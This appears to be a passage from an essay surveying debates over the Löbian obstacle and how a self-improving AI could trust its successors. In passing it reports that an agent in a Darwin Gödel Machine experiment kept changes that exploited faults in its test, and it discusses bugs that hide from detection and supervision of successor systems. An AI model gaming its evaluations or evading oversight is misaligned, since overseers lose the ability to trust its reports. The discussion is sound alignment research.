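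Muehlhauser also objected that formal verification scales badly, because proofs of complicated systems take too much computation and correct specifications take people too long to write. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to cope better, since designers could build them so that their reasons for believing code works were easy to turn into formal proofs. Language models have since written most of the machine-checked proof by Duclaux and colleagues, which is some evidence for this. But people still have to check that the definitions are right, and "keeps the same goals" is much harder to define than the length of a proof.

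### Christiano's case for ordinary evidence

Paul Christiano questioned the need for a special theory in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital. He imagined an agent A that shares our values and estimates things as well as people do. When A considers building an agent B, it can estimate the value of a future with B in it as it would any other quantity. If B has the same goals, A will correctly expect B's existence to be good on the whole. A doesn't need proof that everything B believes is true. If A is well calibrated, it will also make sensible trade-offs between reliability and speed.

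Christiano took more seriously the worry that safe changes might require so much confidence that a careful agent could hardly improve, while careless competitors raced ahead. But he thought people could leave this problem to a human-level AI, which would be as good as they are at engineering reliable systems. He guessed that doing the work in advance would not help very much.

He also thought that talk of "billions" of changes was misleading. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so after a few tens of such changes its ability to design AI would far exceed that of the original. It could save up small changes until together they added 30 per cent to its efficiency. While waiting, it would work at 77 per cent (1/1.3) or more of the speed it could have had. For a 99 per cent chance of making 20 changes without a failure, the risk of failure at each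 can be about one in 2,000.

Grouping changes lets the agent test them together before adopting any of them, but it doesn't by itself make them safer, because the group contains every error in its parts. Christiano added that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so multiplying their separate risks is misleading.

He worried most about errors that would prevent their own detection. Such an error must leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it aims for, and he thought designers could avoid this kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. He also thought that an earlier version of the system could watch its successor at work, and that an unexpected situation was unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. Rare bugs are most dangerous in computer security, where attackers search for them, and he saw no comparable adversary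 in AI design.

This last point is weaker for an agent that tries many changes and keeps those with the best scores, because the search also selects changes that exploit faults in the test. This happened in one of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The researchers noticed, as Christiano would expect, but a more capable agent might be harder to catch.

Calibration is the other weak point in his argument. An agent can check its calibration on questions that come up often, but it has no track record for its first much more capable successor. It may have to extrapolate from smaller changes, and it can't be sure that its errors will stay the same size.

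### How far does human self-trust go?

According to Christiano, people trust themselves to the extent that experience has shown them to be reliable, not because of an axiom. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that further information can override. He applied this to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If he learned that he gave it 49 per cent, he would see that it was true and start to believe it. This is a natural response to new information, but it doesn't give him a stable credence. Once he believes the sentence, it is false, and he would have to change his mind again if he learned his new credence.

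One of the internal reviewers for Open Philanthropy agreed with Christiano and expected reflection to cause no serious trouble for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. The other internal reviewer expected practical agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it helped. For an agent that did act on proofs, this reviewer thought a finite chain of successors would be enough.

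The first reviewer didn't think the question was settled, and suspected that anyone who found the answer obvious hadn't engaged with the argument for studying the obstacle. Proof has been a powerful tool, and nobody knew how future reasoners would work. This reviewer rated the research about as promising as other AI safety work, while the second rated it less promising.

People have experienced only a narrow range of changes to their own reasoning. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein pointed out that people can't yet redesign their own brains, and that the changes they do make are small compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Muehlhauser described his move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he handled evidence and argument but, as far as anyone knows, didn't alter his brain's core learning algorithms. Human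 self-trust therefore shows that a reasoner can manage without proof, but it is much weaker evidence about a reasoner that rebuilds the faculties it uses to judge itself.

### Could ordinary reasoning support a billion changes?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that an AI system would need to prove its changes safe, or that it could. He suggested using martingales, random processes whose expected next value always equals their present value. Such processes can have a low chance of failure over an unlimited number of steps, even when every step is uncertain.

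In an online discussion, Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. Suppose each version of the agent has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe, and the expected score after each change is at least as high as the score before it. If the agent starts at 0.99, its expected score after a million changes is still at least 0.99. Since no score can be higher than 1, the chance that the score is above 0 is also at least 0.99.

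The condition is very demanding. An agent with a score of 0.99 may make a change with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe only if success would raise its score to 1. Once its score is 1, it may take no further risks. Fallenstein concluded that the proposal restated the problem without solving it. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggested a rule under which an agent may take a risk only if it expects the information it gains to reduce its later risks by enough to compensate.

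Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that the agent would still need extreme confidence at most steps, and that experiments couldn't provide it. Judging an early rewrite requires knowing how the system will behave after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having comparable resources.

Steinhardt also argued that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove things about particular programs even though no algorithm can decide such questions for all programs. An agent could choose changes that are easy to analyse, or accept only changes that come with a proof of safety.

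Fallenstein replied that the difficulty was the Löbian obstacle, which arose from the rule of accepting only proven changes, and not undecidability. Steinhardt could see that an agent with this rule would be safe because he assumed that whatever the agent proved was true. The agent couldn't reason the same way about a successor with the same rule.

To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping his values. Fallenstein predicted that the emulation would either fail or realise it couldn't be confident enough and stop long before making a billion changes. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence. Fallenstein would have considered the obstacle less important in practice if given a convincing argument that ordinary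 reasoning could succeed.

Steinhardt didn't think the emulation captured their disagreement. He objected instead that the case for studying Löb's theorem was too abstract, and that his own work on verifying programs counted against it. Fallenstein couldn't describe a realistic AI system that faced the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a general AI system. Fallenstein's second guess was that Steinhardt thought human reasoning made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning could avoid Löb's theorem and be safe enough, even if human reasoning couldn't safely modify itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, and probably the main point on which their intuitions differed.

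Neither Fallenstein nor Christiano could test the prediction about the emulation. Even if Fallenstein was right, that wouldn't refute Christiano, because an emulation that stopped after a few dozen large improvements might already be capable enough to find a better method.

### Does the obstacle affect agents that don't use proofs?

The two sides agreed more about this than the dispute suggests. Replying to the reviewers on MIRI's behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face a similar problem. One reason he gave was that people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI was trying to turn this intuition into a theory, and he pointed to its forthcoming paper on logical induction.

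Soares argued that the problem still matters for agents that rely on heuristics, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. For example, the rule of thumb "trust whatever I conclude later" approximates the soundness schema, which no consistent system of ordinary strength can prove about itself. An agent that follows this rule might never meet a case where the rule fails, but someone who wants to rely on it needs to know what those cases are.

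But inexactness can also help, as in the reflective probability assignments of Christiano and his colleagues, which avoid contradiction because they describe their own probabilities with slight imprecision. Soares's argument is therefore a good reason to find out which forms of self-reference are safe, but it doesn't show that a particular heuristic will fail.

He also answered the suggestion that finite chains of trust might be enough. MIRI had no arithmetical agents that it wanted to run, so it couldn't solve its problem by picking a large number and giving them that much self-trust. It had also tried the reviewers' other idea, an agent that improves separate components, but found it didn't help.

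### Is it worth studying if no real agent meets it?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to begin studying how a standard for making decisions could reproduce itself reliably, using a simple model with one clearly defined difficulty. They did not claim that Gödel's theorems would prevent anyone from building AI or that a real system should use their formalism, and they denied that a practical agent would be a scaled-up version of their model with probabilities added.

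In his post announcing the draft, Yudkowsky went further and claimed that people who couldn't solve such simple problems must be very far from being able to build a stable self-modifying AI. One reader sympathetic to the research thought this was too strong. Engineers often build things that work before anyone has a good theory of them, though they usually learn from failures along the way.

Soares described the obstacle as a symptom of a more basic gap in the theory of reasoning. He imagined designing a safe system with unlimited resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for problems that nobody could solve even then. The best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference. One could often treat this symptom on its own, but he hoped that studying it would reveal what was missing.

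Christiano agreed that reasoning under logical uncertainty raised open questions and that self-reference might be a useful test case. But he saw little promise in techniques that "license" an agent to build successors without also improving its predictions. Logical induction meets this standard better than the waterfalls do, because it is a theory of prediction that also includes a form of self-trust.

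They differed more over whether an early mistake could become permanent. If designers built an agent that rejected some valid pattern of reasoning, the agent would regard the pattern as an error and might build successors that rejected it too. Christiano expected an effective reasoner to adopt any pattern that led to correct predictions, much as it would adopt a law of nature. This seems plausible for patterns the agent can test often, but it is less reassuring for reasoning about rare or irreversible events, where the agent may not get a second chance to learn.

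### How much assurance is required?

Soares guessed that his underlying disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI act in human interests without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He thought it would be very hard. He was also more hopeful than the reviewers that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI arrived first. Neither question is about Löb's theorem, so a new result in logic could not have resolved them.

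A reviewer of another MIRI paper argued instead that a system that misses certain patterns can be perfectly safe, as long as it is suitably uncertain about what it can't prove. A system whose beliefs are sure to become accurate eventually may still be certain of unproven claims when it has to act. The reviewer recommended work on systematic overconfidence. For example, Q-learning, a common way to train agents with rewards, tends to overestimate how good situations are, and a variant called double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

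Allowing fewer kinds of change also reduces the assurance needed. In 2024 Demski published *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help proving tiling theorems. A commenter suggested assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. Designers would then have to justify the top level only once, and its errors would share one cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly fits this description, since its language model and selection procedure stayed fixed.

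Demski doubted that a fixed top level would be enough if nobody understood the algorithms it found. The trained system might contain agents with their own views about self-improvement, and the designers would have no way to rule this out. He added that knowing how the system would behave after unlimited training wouldn't help, because an interesting system would take too long to reach that behavior.

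In the same exchange, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and that their solutions looked less suspicious. He also preferred to prove that a whole system had certain safety properties, rather than require the system to prove that each of its actions was safe. Proof still has a role in this approach, but the designers supply it instead of the system.

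Others have kept working on agents that use proofs. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent could prove that safety proofs will exist in future instead of proving safety directly. The parent in the registers example can already do this. The proposal changes what the parent has to prove, but whoever accepts this standard still has to infer "good" from "provably good".

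The agent itself may also demand assurance before it modifies itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI system able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear more capable AI. He allows that a system might still improve itself if it failed to recognise the danger or had solved the problem of giving its successor the right goals. If he is right, an agent's willingness to modify itself is poor evidence that the modification is safe, since an agent that had overlooked the risk would be just as willing.
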